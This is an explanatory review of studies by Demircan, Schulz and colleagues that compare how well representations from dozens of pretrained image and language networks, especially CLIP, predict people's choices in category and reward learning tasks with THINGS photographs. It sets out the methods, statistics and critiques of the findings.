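# How well neural network representations predict human learning from images: the study by Demircan, Schulz and colleagues

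## Up to 2022: how human and network representations were compared

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as people and artificial neural networks, represent things in similar ways. Cognitive scientists study it because a network that represents the world as people do could serve as a model of the mind. Machine learning researchers hope it will make their software more robust. Most of this work compares how people and networks recognise objects, or how similar they judge objects to be. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) studied learning instead. They had people learn hidden rules about everyday photographs, then tested which of 86 pretrained networks represent those photographs in a way that predicts the people's choices.

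The study came from cognitive scientist Eric Schulz's group. According to Helmholtz Munich's page *Dr. Eric Schulz*, he led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen from 2019 to 2023 and has since directed the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich.

A representation is a list of numbers that describes an image or a word. An apple might score 0.9 for red, 0.8 for round, 0.9 for food and 0 for metal, while a fire engine would have a similar score for red but mostly different scores for the rest. ResNet18, a small image network that the Schulz group used in its first experiment, turns each photograph into 512 numbers at its second-to-last layer. The numbers in a network rarely stand for properties that a person could name, so researchers mostly compare which pictures get similar lists and which get very different ones.

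Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They treat value alignment, the attempt to build AI that fits human values, as a separate goal. For example, a network could group photographs exactly as people do and still be part of a system that pursues an aim nobody wanted.

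### The kinds of network

A supervised network trains on images that people have labelled, usually from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. It takes in a photograph, outputs a label such as "beagle", and adjusts its internal weights when the label is wrong.

Self-supervised networks learn without labels, using a training target derived from the images themselves. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and runs both through the same network. Training moves the representations of the two copies closer together and further from those of every other image in the batch. A linear classifier using SimCLR's representations classified 76.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, matching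 a supervised network of the common ResNet-50 design.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) applies the same contrastive training to pictures and words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has one network for images and one for text. According to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), each training step takes N pictures with their N captions and considers all N × N possible pairs. Training raises the similarity between the two representations in each real pair and lowers it in the wrong ones. With 100 pictures, there are 100 real pairs and 9,900 wrong ones. Captions mention what their writers found worth mentioning, so CLIP's training data includes a good deal of human judgement.

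Language-only networks have never processed an image. To include them in the 2023 study, Demircan and colleagues gave most of them the words "A photo of" followed by the name of the object. These networks therefore represent every photograph of an apple, red or green, in the same way.

### Recognition and similarity

Researchers usually compared such networks with people in two ways. One was the object recognition test, in which people and networks name what is in a picture and researchers compare their errors. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) summarize the results up to then in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. Networks trained on ImageNet make different errors from people, do worse on distorted images, and rely more on texture and less on shape. Networks trained on larger datasets make somewhat more human-like errors.

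A mismatch in these tests is more informative than a match, because two systems can give every picture the same name and still represent the pictures quite differently. Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list but work in very different ways.

Similarity judgements measure the representation more directly. People rate how alike two pictures are, arrange pictures on a screen so that the distances between them reflect how similar they look, or do an odd-one-out task, in which they see three images and pick the one least like the other two. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the odd-one-out task, which is that people need not agree on what "7 out of 10 similar" means, or even be able to put a number on similarity. Earlier comparisons between networks and similarity judgements were small. In 2018, Peterson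 and others compared five networks with people's similarity ratings for six sets of 120 images.

### THINGS and its 49 features

Larger comparisons needed a larger and less arbitrary set of pictures. In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) collected 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, with at least 12 photographs of each. They took the 8,671 most concrete nouns from a list of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness. They then removed by hand fictitious creatures, places, people in roles such as "doctor" and much else. After sorting out words with several meanings, they had 3,228 candidates. They showed online workers a picture of each and dropped those that the workers did not reliably call by the expected name. THINGS is therefore a good sample of concrete, nameable objects on natural backgrounds, but it leaves out scenes, events and anything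 abstract.

The features that the Schulz group later turned into hidden rules come from odd-one-out choices on these objects. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, collected 1,450,119 usable choices from online workers, who saw three photographs at a time without captions. These choices cover about 0.13 percent of the more than one billion possible triplets. Whether two objects seem to go together depends heavily on the third. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. Shown with a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

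Their method gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and measures the similarity s of two objects by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The probability that people group objects i and j, and so leave out k, is then

P(i with j) = exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,j)) + exp(s(i,k)) + exp(s(j,k))]

If the three similarities were 2, 1 and 0, the model would give the most similar pair about a 67 percent chance of being chosen, and the other pairs about 24 and 9 percent. A computer adjusts all the lists to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the sum of all the entries. The penalty drives most entries towards zero, so only a few features matter for each object. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 features and removed the many that were almost empty after fitting, which left 49. A typical object has a value above zero on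 14 of them.

No one specified in advance what the features should mean, but most are easy to interpret. One is high for animals, another for metal objects and another for red things. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on a follow-up paper by the same team, calls it striking how consistently people could label most of the 49 features.

The features also predict people's choices well. On new triplets, the model picked the same odd one out as people did 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, Zheng and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at 67.3 percent, using triplets that at least 20 people had answered. The best representation built from text alone reached 49.3 percent.

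The exact number of features, 49, is less reliable than the features themselves. When Zheng and colleagues refitted the model 11 times from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 features, and any two fits had about 39 in common. A later version, fitted to 4.7 million choices, has 66. The original features also describe only one photograph per kind of object. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the example of an apple. If the apple in that photograph was red, the features describe a green apple as red too. Anyone who applies the features to the other photographs in THINGS carries over this error.

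### What the field held in 2022

Muttenthaler and colleagues made what was then the most thorough comparison of networks with similarity judgements, released as a preprint in 2022 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. For each triplet of THINGS photographs, they found the two whose network representations pointed in the most similar direction (the cosine similarity) and took the third as the network's odd one out. A network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human answer, with a ceiling of 67.22 percent.

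They found that a network's accuracy on ImageNet was barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.099), and its number of parameters made no visible difference. They then compared networks that differed in only one respect. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective scored about the same, while ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives scored very differently. Among self-supervised methods, SimCLR and another method that pushes the representations of different images apart agreed with people better than three methods that only pull together the representations of copies of the same image.

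Training data also mattered. The best networks were those trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP, and one trained on a huge private set of labelled images. Their lead was inconsistent on the raw representations, and the image-and-text networks were among the worst for vehicles. The lead became clear after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which stretches and rotates a representation to match human choices, and tested it on images left out of the fitting. The image-and-text and large-data networks then all scored between 60 and 61.5 percent, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers concluded that more data alone would probably not close the rest of the gap.

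Two smaller datasets, each from 20 people who arranged pictures on a screen, gave the same overall pattern, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the odd-one-out task. The accepted answer in 2022 was therefore that training data and objective affect alignment, while size and architecture have almost no effect. The Schulz group's later study contradicted the claim about size.

These comparisons all concern similarity judgments, which are a rather special use of a representation. Demircan and colleagues return to the example of an apple. People can use what they know about it to predict its taste, the environmental cost of growing it or its place in a myth, depending on what they need. To learn any of these from experience, a person has to find out which few features matter and ignore the rest. Cosine similarity includes every feature, so if only a handful of a network's 512 numbers carry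 information about metal, they will barely affect its odd-one-out choices. A learner who needs to know about metal could still put all the weight on them. A network can therefore predict human similarity judgments badly and still be a good basis for learning, and the reverse is also possible.

### The 2022 pilot

The Schulz group first tried a learning task in *Decision-Making with Naturalistic Options* (Demircan, Pettini and colleagues, 2022). They recruited 25 people online, and each person made 150 choices between two photographs. The 300 photographs came from THINGS, and none appeared twice. Each was worth between 0 and 100 points, in proportion to the first of the 49 features, which runs from natural to metallic or artificial. A bicycle pedal was worth a lot and a bunch of grapes very little. Participants knew only that the rewards were not random. After each choice, they saw how many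 points each photograph was worth.

Participants learned the task within a few dozen choices. No picture appeared twice, so they must have learned something about the objects rather than remembered which pictures gave rewards.

Demircan and colleagues built four models of a learner. Each receives the 49 features of every picture, updates after every trial and estimates what the next two pictures are worth. A regression then predicts the human choice from the difference between the two estimates. The score is McFadden's R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a random model. A score of 0 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction. The "model frequency" in the table below is the estimated share of people whom a model describes best.

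| Learner model | How it estimates the reward | Model frequency | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum of all the features | .87 | .2792 |
| Gaussian process | From the rewards of earlier pictures with similar features | .11 | .2786 |
| Single cue | From the one feature that has predicted best so far | near 0 | .03 |
| Equal weighting | All features added up, with one weight for the total | near 0 | .005 |

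The linear model scores best, but the size of its lead looks very different in the two columns of numbers. Over 3,750 choices, a gap of .0006 in R² is less than two points of log-likelihood, which a few odd choices could produce. The linear model seems to fit most individuals slightly better without predicting choices noticeably better overall. The safe conclusion is that people combined or compared many features, and that the two crude shortcuts describe their choices badly.

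When Demircan and colleagues split the session into three blocks of 50 trials, a different model did best in each. The linear model led in the first block (frequency .97, R² .18), the single-cue model in the second (.58 and .32) and the Gaussian process in the third (.52 and .36). They take this to mean that people began by weighing many features, then relied on the most useful one, and finally chose by resemblance to earlier pictures as the task became automatic. Earlier experiments with artificial stimuli had found a similar shift from many features to one. The evidence for this account is thin, however. The best models in the second and third blocks each describe only a little over half of the 25 participants, and Demircan and colleagues do not explain how the single-cue model can have an R² of .03 over the whole session but .32 in the second block.

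In the last analysis, the researchers ran the photographs through ResNet18 and gave the learner models its 512 numbers in place of the 49 features. The linear model's R² fell to .17, and the other three models dropped to about chance. The comparison favored the 49 features, because the reward was itself one of them. When a single regression used the linear model's estimates from both sources, the network's contribution was statistically significant (p < .001), which suggests that people responded to something in the pictures that the 49 features miss. But the contribution was small, since R² with both sources was .28, the same to two decimals as with the 49 features alone.

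The pilot tested only one rule and one network. Participants always saw both rewards, so they never had to choose an unpromising picture to learn about it. Demircan and colleagues suggested testing other networks, and in 2023 they tested 86.

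## 2023: two image-learning experiments and the first result

The full study kept the pilot's central feature, photographs that never repeat, and added a second task, two more hidden rules and many more networks. In June 2023, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues reported the first results, for 48 networks, in *Language Aligned Visual Representations Predict Human Behavior in Naturalistic Learning Tasks*. The 2024 version covered 86.

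### The two tasks

In the category learning task, people sorted photographs into gifts for two dinosaurs, Julty and Folty, pressing a key to assign one photograph per trial. The instructions said that the dinosaurs never like the same gifts, but not what either one likes. After each choice, the screen showed whether it was right. Because there were only two dinosaurs, people could infer the correct answer after an error, so they could learn as much from an error as from a success.

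The hidden rule used one of the 49 features of the task embedding, which Zheng and colleagues had derived from odd-one-out choices. Demircan and colleagues took the three features that explain the most variance in the embedding: how metallic or artificial an object is, how related it is to food, and how related it is to animals. They assigned one of these features to each participant. The half of that person's photographs with higher values on the feature belonged to one dinosaur, and the rest belonged to the other.

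In the reward learning task, participants saw two photographs on each trial and tried to pick the one worth more points. A photograph's points were its value on the hidden feature, rescaled to range from 0 to 100 across each person's photographs. As in the pilot, participants saw both rewards after choosing.

| | Category learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 98 | 99 |
| People kept | 91 | 82 |
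| Trials | 120, one photograph each | 60, two photographs each |
| Feedback | Right or wrong, for 2 seconds | Both rewards, for 1.5 seconds, then a blank screen for 1 second |
| Pay | £1.50, plus up to £6 for performance | £2, plus up to £4 for performance |
| Median duration | 12 min 38 s | 9 min 26 s |

All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Nobody who had done the reward task could do the category task. Participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before starting, and they had no time limit for each choice.

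The researchers drew a new set of 120 photographs for every participant. They divided the values of the hidden feature into five equal bins, drew kinds of object evenly from the bins, and picked a random photograph of each. A random sample would have spoiled both tasks, because most objects score close to zero on any one feature. For example, most objects in THINGS are not animals, so splitting a random sample at the median would mostly separate some non-animals from others.

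### How well people learned

The researchers excluded everyone who got less than half of the trials right, which removed 7 people from category learning and 17 from reward learning. The remaining participants include people who learned and some lucky guessers, because someone who guesses on every trial is about as likely to finish above 50 percent as below it. If the 17 people excluded from reward learning were guessers, a similar number probably stayed in. The exclusion also raises the average score slightly, since the remaining guessers would average about 55 percent over 60 trials.

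Most participants did much better than that. Demircan and colleagues analysed the choices with mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates an average effect while allowing for differences between people. In category learning, the average log-odds of a correct choice were 1.14 (standard error 0.09), or about 76 percent correct for a typical participant at an average point in the session. Participants also became more accurate over the trials (0.32 ± 0.05, p < .001).

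For reward learning, the regression predicted whether people chose the picture on the right. The difference in reward between the two pictures had a strong effect (0.89 ± 0.07, p < .001), which grew over the session (interaction 0.34 ± 0.04, p < .001). Trial number alone had no effect (0.002 ± 0.03, p = .93), so people did not increasingly favour one side of the screen.

A handful of examples was clearly enough for many people to work out roughly what mattered. When the researchers tested each trial separately, accuracy was above chance from trial 7 in category learning (t(90) = 2.25, p = .01) and from trial 6 in reward learning (t(81) = 3.01, p = .002). Those values correspond to 56 of 91 people and 54 of 82 people choosing correctly. By then, participants in the category task had found out where six photographs belonged, and those in the reward task had seen what ten were worth. The exact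 trial does not mean much, since a larger sample would have made a smaller advantage detectable sooner.

### From a representation to a score

The next step was to find out which networks represent the photographs in a way that predicts these choices. For each network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record its representation. For a language network, use a sentence that names the object (in this first version, "This is the image of a" and then the name).
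2. Before each trial t, fit a simple linear model, the learner, to the representations and outcomes from trials 1 to t − 1. Start from scratch each time.
3. Use the learner to predict the outcome of trial t.
4. Fit a regression that predicts human choices from the learner's predictions. Leave out one trial at a time, and record the probability that the regression gives to the person's actual choice on that trial.
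5. Turn these probabilities into McFadden's R².

For category learning, the learner is a regularised logistic regression. It finds the weights w that minimise

−Σ [yᵢ log h(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − h(xᵢ))] + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over trials 1 to t − 1. Here xᵢ is the representation of photograph i, and yᵢ is 1 if it belongs to one dinosaur and 0 if it belongs to the other. The predicted probability of the first dinosaur is h(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)). The sum grows when the learner gives the correct dinosaur a low probability, and the last term grows when the weights are large. Without that penalty, a learner with 512 weights could fit ten photographs perfectly and still predict the eleventh badly.

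For each participant, the researchers chose the penalty strength, α, that made the learner most accurate at the task. Because they used the same value for the whole session, even early predictions depend slightly on outcomes the participant had not yet seen.

For reward learning, the learner is a Bayesian linear regression. It starts from the assumption that each weight is probably near zero, with variance 1/λ, and that rewards vary around the learner's predictions with variance 1/β. After some trials, its best estimate of the weights is

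m = β S Xᵀy, where S⁻¹ = λI + β XᵀX

Each row of X is the representation of one photograph shown so far, y contains the photographs' rewards, and I is the identity matrix. λ and β take the values that make the observed rewards most probable.

As an invented example, suppose that each representation has only two numbers, that λ and β are both 1, and that the learner has seen one photograph, (1, 0), worth 80 points. Then S⁻¹ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the weights are (40, 0). The first weight is 40 rather than 80 because a single photograph is weak evidence and the starting assumption pulls the estimate towards zero. The second weight is still 0 because the photograph's second number is 0. If the next pair is (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the learner values the first picture at 36 points and the second at 4.

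The difference, 32 points, then goes into the regression on human choices. If d is the difference in estimated value between the right and left pictures, after rescaling, the probability that person p chooses the right one is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + bₚ)d))

where b is the average slope across people and bₚ is this person's departure from it. The slope is steep for someone who nearly always chooses as the learner predicts and close to zero for someone who chooses at random. In category learning, the learner's estimated probability takes the place of d.

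The procedure fits only this slope to human choices; the learner's weights come entirely from the task outcomes. If the weights were also fitted to human choices, a network with hundreds or thousands of numbers per picture could match 120 choices simply because it had so many weights to adjust. Because the learner is simple, its match to people's choices also depends mostly on the representation. In a follow-up on the same data, *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) write that richer representations make it easier for a minimal learner to match people's choices.

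However, the score mixes human-likeness with accuracy on the task. People mostly chose correctly, so any learner that chooses correctly will usually match their choices. The learner also has a perfect memory and gives the first trial as much weight as the latest, which is unlikely to be true of people. A low score could therefore be due to the learner rather than the representation.

### What McFadden's R² can and cannot show

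McFadden's R² compares a model with a coin toss, which has a negative log-likelihood of 120 × ln 2 = 83.2 over 120 choices between two options. In another invented example, a model with a negative log-likelihood of 58.2 on the same choices has an R² of 1 − 58.2/83.2 = 0.30. This is a modest improvement, since the model gives the person's actual choice a probability of about 62 percent on a typical trial, instead of 50.

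The usual definition uses a slightly different baseline. SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* describes it as a model with only an intercept, which captures only how often people choose each option overall. The difference should be small here because half of each person's photographs belonged to each dinosaur. SAS also gives 0 and 1 as the limits of the index, but with left-out trials the score can fall below 0 because a model can predict new choices worse than random guessing.

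Nobody knows how high a score could go. Zheng and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for the odd-one-out task because many people answered the same triplets. In the learning tasks, each participant saw different photographs, so there were no shared trials for measuring agreement, and Demircan and colleagues report no ceiling.

Suppose people are right 76 percent of the time in category learning and their errors are completely unpredictable. A model given the right answer on every trial would then have an R² of roughly 0.20. It could do better only by predicting which errors people make, when they make them, or who makes them. Scores well below 1 therefore do not mean that a model has failed, but it is impossible to tell how much of the predictable behaviour even the best network captures.

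### The ranking of June 2023

All 48 networks predicted human choices better than chance in both tasks, although none had been trained on either. The same seven networks predicted choices better than the task embedding in both tasks. Six were versions of CLIP, and the other was ViT-H/14, a large supervised vision transformer.

The preprint reports its results as negative log-likelihoods. The table below converts some of them to McFadden's R². The baseline is random guessing, with a 50% chance for each option, across all 10,920 category choices and all 4,920 reward choices. The table also includes two checks in which the researchers changed the learner or the representation.

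| Representation | Category: main | Category: sparse | Category: 49 components | Reward: main | Reward: sparse | Reward: 49 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | .134 | .069 | .029 | .152 | .034 | .051 |
| CLIP-RN50x4 | .109 | .084 | .031 | .140 | .099 | .105 |
| ViT-H/14 (supervised) | .109 | .049 | .041 | .115 | .058 | .068 |
| Task embedding | .078 | .077 | .092 | .113 | .129 | .130 |
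| Universal Sentence Encoder (language) | .065 | .054 | .022 | .109 | .083 | .078 |
| ResNet-50 (supervised) | .067 | .042 | .021 | .049 | .029 | .067 |

With the main learner, CLIP clearly outperforms the task embedding in both tasks. ViT-H/14 is well ahead in category learning, but its lead in reward learning is only about six points of log-likelihood over 4,920 choices, which is too small to mean much.

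Below the top networks, the ranking depends a good deal on the task. Among the networks in the preprint's table, the self-supervised network SimCLR ranks 15th for category learning and 44th for reward learning. The lowest-ranked networks overall are CORnet-S, which is modelled on the primate visual system, and seven networks from a project called Harmonization, which trains networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

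The table also has some minor errors. It lists 47 networks and five versions of CLIP, while the text gives 48 and six. PIRL and SwAV, two networks trained by different methods, have the same main scores to two decimal places in both tasks, which looks like a copying error. Neither network is near the top, so the main result does not depend on their scores.

The task embedding was not the best predictor of people's choices, which is surprising because the hidden rule was one of its features. But predicting people's choices includes predicting their mistakes. Demircan and colleagues show examples from the second half of the reward task in which the participant and all the CLIP-based learners favoured the picture worth less, while the learner using the task embedding favoured the one worth more. One likely reason is that the embedding describes only the kind of object, whereas people and CLIP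 respond to the particular photograph.

### Two checks on the learner

The main learner spreads weight across many features. For the first check, the researchers replaced it with sparse learners, which push most weights to zero. In category learning, they penalised the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, and in reward learning, they gave each weight its own prior variance. CLIP's advantage almost disappeared. Only CLIP-RN50x4 still beat the task embedding, and only in category learning.

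The second check was meant to remove any effect of having more features. They reduced every representation to its first 49 principal components, the 49 directions in which a participant's photographs varied most. No network then beat the task embedding in either task. A separate test found no significant relation between the number of features in a representation and how well it predicted human learning (τ = .19, p = .07).

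Demircan and colleagues conclude that neither the type of learner nor the size of the representation explains their findings. That conclusion is too strong for the comparison with the task embedding, because CLIP's lead over the embedding mostly vanishes in both checks. But both checks also favour the embedding. A sparse learner suits it because the rule is exactly one of its features, while a network may spread the same information over hundreds of numbers. Cutting each representation to 49 components removes nothing from the embedding, which has only 49 features, but can remove a lot from a network's representation.

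A fairer comparison uses the version that works best for each representation. The five CLIP models in the table still beat the task embedding in both tasks, while ViT-H/14 does so only in category learning. So CLIP's lead holds up, but it applies to CLIP combined with a learner that draws on many features at once.

### The claim about language

The preprint's title credits CLIP's success to language, and the abstract says the findings "emphasize the role of language in shaping human cognition". The results give this idea some support. Every version of CLIP did well, whether its image network was a ResNet or a vision transformer, so the advantage probably comes from something about how CLIP is trained.

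CLIP's advantage may not come from language. It also trained on hundreds of times as many images as most of the image networks in the comparison, which used only ImageNet, and these results cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the larger dataset. ViT-H/14 also beat the task embedding, without training on captions. None of the networks trained only on language beat it with the main learner, but they were at a disadvantage because they received only the object's name.

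Even if captions were the whole explanation, that would not show that language shapes how people learn these rules. People might notice the things they mention in captions even without having words for them. Learning from captions could then make a network more human-like even though language played no part in forming the human representations. To show that language affects human learning, an experiment would have to vary language in people, for example by keeping them from silently naming the objects while they learn. Whether captions matter for networks is easier to test, by comparing networks trained on the same images with and without captions.

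## 2024: which properties of a network go with human-like choices

The enlarged study appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. It used the same human data as the 2023 preprint but tested more networks. An earlier version of the conference abstract covers 77 networks, and the final paper covers 86.

Demircan and colleagues also changed the emphasis. The 2023 title called the successful representations "language aligned", but the new title does not mention language. In both 2024 abstracts, they describe the size of the training dataset as "a core determinant" of alignment with human choices. They call contrastive training on images and text "a common feature" of the networks that predicted people well. On their conference slides, they still wrote that multimodal models, those trained on both images and text, are "particularly human-like".

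### The ranking

All but one of the 86 networks predicted human choices better than chance, though a January 2025 revision of the paper reports one exception in its discussion and three in its results. CLIP-style networks took the top seven places in category learning and the top six in reward learning. Sixteen networks beat the task embedding in category learning, 14 of them CLIP-style, and seven beat it in reward learning, six of them CLIP-style. The supervised ViT-H/14 again beat it in both tasks. The other network that beat it in category learning was a human-aligned version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network.

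The table below gives McFadden's R² for some of the networks, converted from the negative log-likelihoods that Demircan and colleagues published in the revision. OpenCLIP is a public re-creation of CLIP, trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions.

| Representation | Training images | Category learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 400 million | .134 | .152 |
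| OpenCLIP-ViT-H | 2 billion | .125 | .104 |
| OpenCLIP-ViT-L | 400 million | .113 | .090 |
| Task embedding | none | .078 | .113 |
| ResNet-50 (supervised) | 1.28 million | .067 | .049 |
| DINOv2-ViT-G (self-supervised) | 142 million | .047 | .031 |

All six winners in reward learning are original CLIP networks. The OpenCLIP networks beat the task embedding in category learning but fell below it in reward learning. CLIP-ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP-ViT-L have the same number of parameters, kind of objective and number of training images, but their reward learning scores are far apart. Neither the use of captions nor the number of images can explain this gap. It could come from which pictures and captions each training set contained, or from details of the training.

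As in the preprint, a network can predict people's choices better than the task embedding does when the learner using it makes some of the same mistakes as people. The learner was right on 78 percent of trials with the task embedding and on 72 percent with CLIP-ViT-L/14. In a hypothetical example, a person gets 76 of 100 trials right. A learner that gets 78 right, with errors unrelated to the person's, agrees with the person on about 65 trials. A learner that gets 72 right agrees on 68 if ten of its errors fall on trials the person also got wrong.

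Some of the shared mistakes involved pictures with clearly different values. In the nine examples that Demircan and colleagues show, the chosen picture was worth 4 to 42 points less than the other.

### Size, data and accuracy

To find out why some networks predict people better, Demircan and colleagues correlated each network's R², pooled over the two tasks, with six of its properties. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. They left out the language networks for most properties, since image and language networks are hard to compare on size or training data.

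| Property | Correlation with R² | Correlation with task accuracy | With R², holding accuracy constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | .73 | | |
| CKA with the task embedding | .67 | .84 | .15 |
| Number of training images | .52 | .73 | −.03 |
| Number of parameters | .48 | .45 | .25 |
| Class separation | .29 | .36 | .04 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | −.32 | −.46 | .03 |

The first two columns of numbers come from the paper. The last column contains partial correlations calculated from them with the standard formula. It is only a rough guide, because the published correlations do not all cover the same networks.

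Task accuracy, or how often the learner answers correctly using a given representation, correlates most strongly with how well that representation predicts people's choices. This is unsurprising because people mostly answered correctly too. The other correlations mostly disappear when accuracy is held constant, so more training data may make a network's choices more human-like mainly by making the task easier to learn from its representations. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, since CLIP-ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP-ViT-L both reach 72 percent but differ greatly in how well they predict people's choices.

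The correlation with the number of training images also rests on only five dataset sizes among the image networks. Every network trained on 400 million images or more is CLIP-style or derived from a CLIP-style network, so the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of captions. DINOv2, the main network trained on a large dataset without captions, does poorly. Its largest version trained on over 100 times as many images as ResNet-50 but predicts people's choices less well in both tasks.

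Networks from the same family are also not independent data points. About 80 of the 86 are image networks, and 21 of those were trained with a CLIP-style objective or started from a network that was. Several are the same network before and after a modification. The usual significance tests assume independence, so the reported p-values are too small.

The finding on size contradicts Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding for odd-one-out choices. Colin Conwell and others had also found no consistent link between a network's number of parameters and how well it matches activity in the visual cortex. Demircan and colleagues suggest that size matters in their study because learning tasks require more of a representation.

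A simpler explanation is that larger networks in the study also tended to be trained on more data (correlation .59). The parameter counts may also overstate the size of CLIP networks. The revision lists 149.6 million parameters for CLIP-ViT-B/16 and 86.6 million for a supervised network with the same image architecture. The extra parameters are probably in CLIP's text network, which isn't used to represent photographs.

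### Three measures of the representation itself

Class separation measures how tightly a network groups photographs of the same kind of object:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a kind) / (average distance overall)

The distance between two photographs is 1 minus their cosine similarity. If photographs of the same kind of object are on average 0.3 apart, and photographs in general are 0.6 apart, the class separation is 0.5. CLIP-ViT-L/14 has a class separation of .58. Class separation correlates weakly with R² (.29, p = .01), which makes sense for these tasks, because a learner who needs to know whether something is food gains little from a network that separates apples cleanly from pears.

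Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar a network's representation is to the task embedding:

CKA = ‖XᵀT‖² / (‖TᵀT‖ · ‖XᵀX‖)

Each row of T holds the 49 features of one photograph, and the same row of X holds the network's numbers for that photograph. Every column is shifted to average zero. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and near 0 if they have almost nothing in common. CLIP-ViT-L/14 scores .58, and the supervised network ConvNeXt-S scores .11.

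The high correlation between CKA and R² (.67, or .71 in the revision) partly results from the study's design. The hidden rules came from the task embedding, so the rules are easier to learn from a network that resembles the embedding. The correlation of .84 between CKA and task accuracy fits this explanation.

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which a set of representations really varies. A network may use 768 numbers per photograph, but if the photographs all lie near a curved surface within that space, two numbers are enough to give a position on it. Demircan and colleagues estimated the dimensionality with a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each photograph to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly over d dimensions, the share of points for which r₂/r₁ is greater than some number x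 is

P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

On a line (d = 1), the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for about one point in a thousand, because there is much more room at slightly larger distances. TwoNN estimates d from the observed ratios of the two distances. The estimate is about 14 for CLIP-ViT-L/14 and 19 for ResNet-50.

Networks with lower dimensionality predicted people's choices better, but the link is weak and its size uncertain. The conference paper reports a correlation of −.32 and the revision −.24, both with p = .03. With about 80 networks, that p-value matches a correlation of −.24, not −.32. Multimodal networks account for most of the link in the conference paper and all of it in the revision. DINOv2 is again an exception, because its versions predict people's choices poorly even though their dimensionalities,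 between 11 and 14, are among the lowest in the study.

Earlier studies of the visual cortex had different results. Elmoznino and Bonner reported that networks with higher dimensionality predict brain activity better, and Conwell and others found no link. Demircan and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is again that learning tasks demand more of a representation. The other is that the earlier studies measured dimensionality from principal components, which are straight lines through the data. This method counts two dimensions for points on a circle, even though one number is enough to give a position along it.

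Newer evidence favours the explanation based on measurement. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Like TwoNN, their measure uses distances between neighbours. For a point z, it is

m(z) = 1 / [average of log(T_K / T_j) for j = 1 to K − 1]

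where T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. Averaging m over all points gives the dimensionality of the network's representation. With K = 2, the formula uses the same ratio as TwoNN, and a larger K takes in more of the overall shape of the data.

Networks with lower local dimensionality predicted brain activity better, classified ImageNet images more accurately and resembled each other more. Larger networks and those trained on larger datasets tended to have lower dimensionality and predict brain activity better. The participants were not learning a rule, so the effects of dimensionality and size do not seem to require a demanding task. Yu and colleagues conclude that local structure matters more than global structure. The brain results support this less clearly than the others, because the best neighbourhood size was 1,000 images for brain prediction but 50 for both ImageNet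 accuracy and similarity between networks.

### The same images with and without captions

To separate the effect of captions from that of data, Demircan and colleagues used networks that Norman Mu and others had trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Mu's group used three objectives: CLIP, SimCLR (which ignores the captions), and the two combined. They trained a small, a base and a large network with each objective. The table gives averages over the three sizes, calculated from the figures in the revision.

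| Measure | SimCLR | CLIP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², category learning | .063 | .072 | .084 |
| R², reward learning | .053 | .073 | .090 |
| Task accuracy | .67 | .68 | .70 |
| Class separation | .48 | .40 | .44 |
| CKA with the task embedding | .47 | .43 | .50 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality | 18.5 | 23.2 | 21.1 |

CLIP predicted people's choices better than SimCLR at every size, and combining the two methods predicted them best. The advantage of CLIP-style networks is therefore not due only to the number of images they train on.

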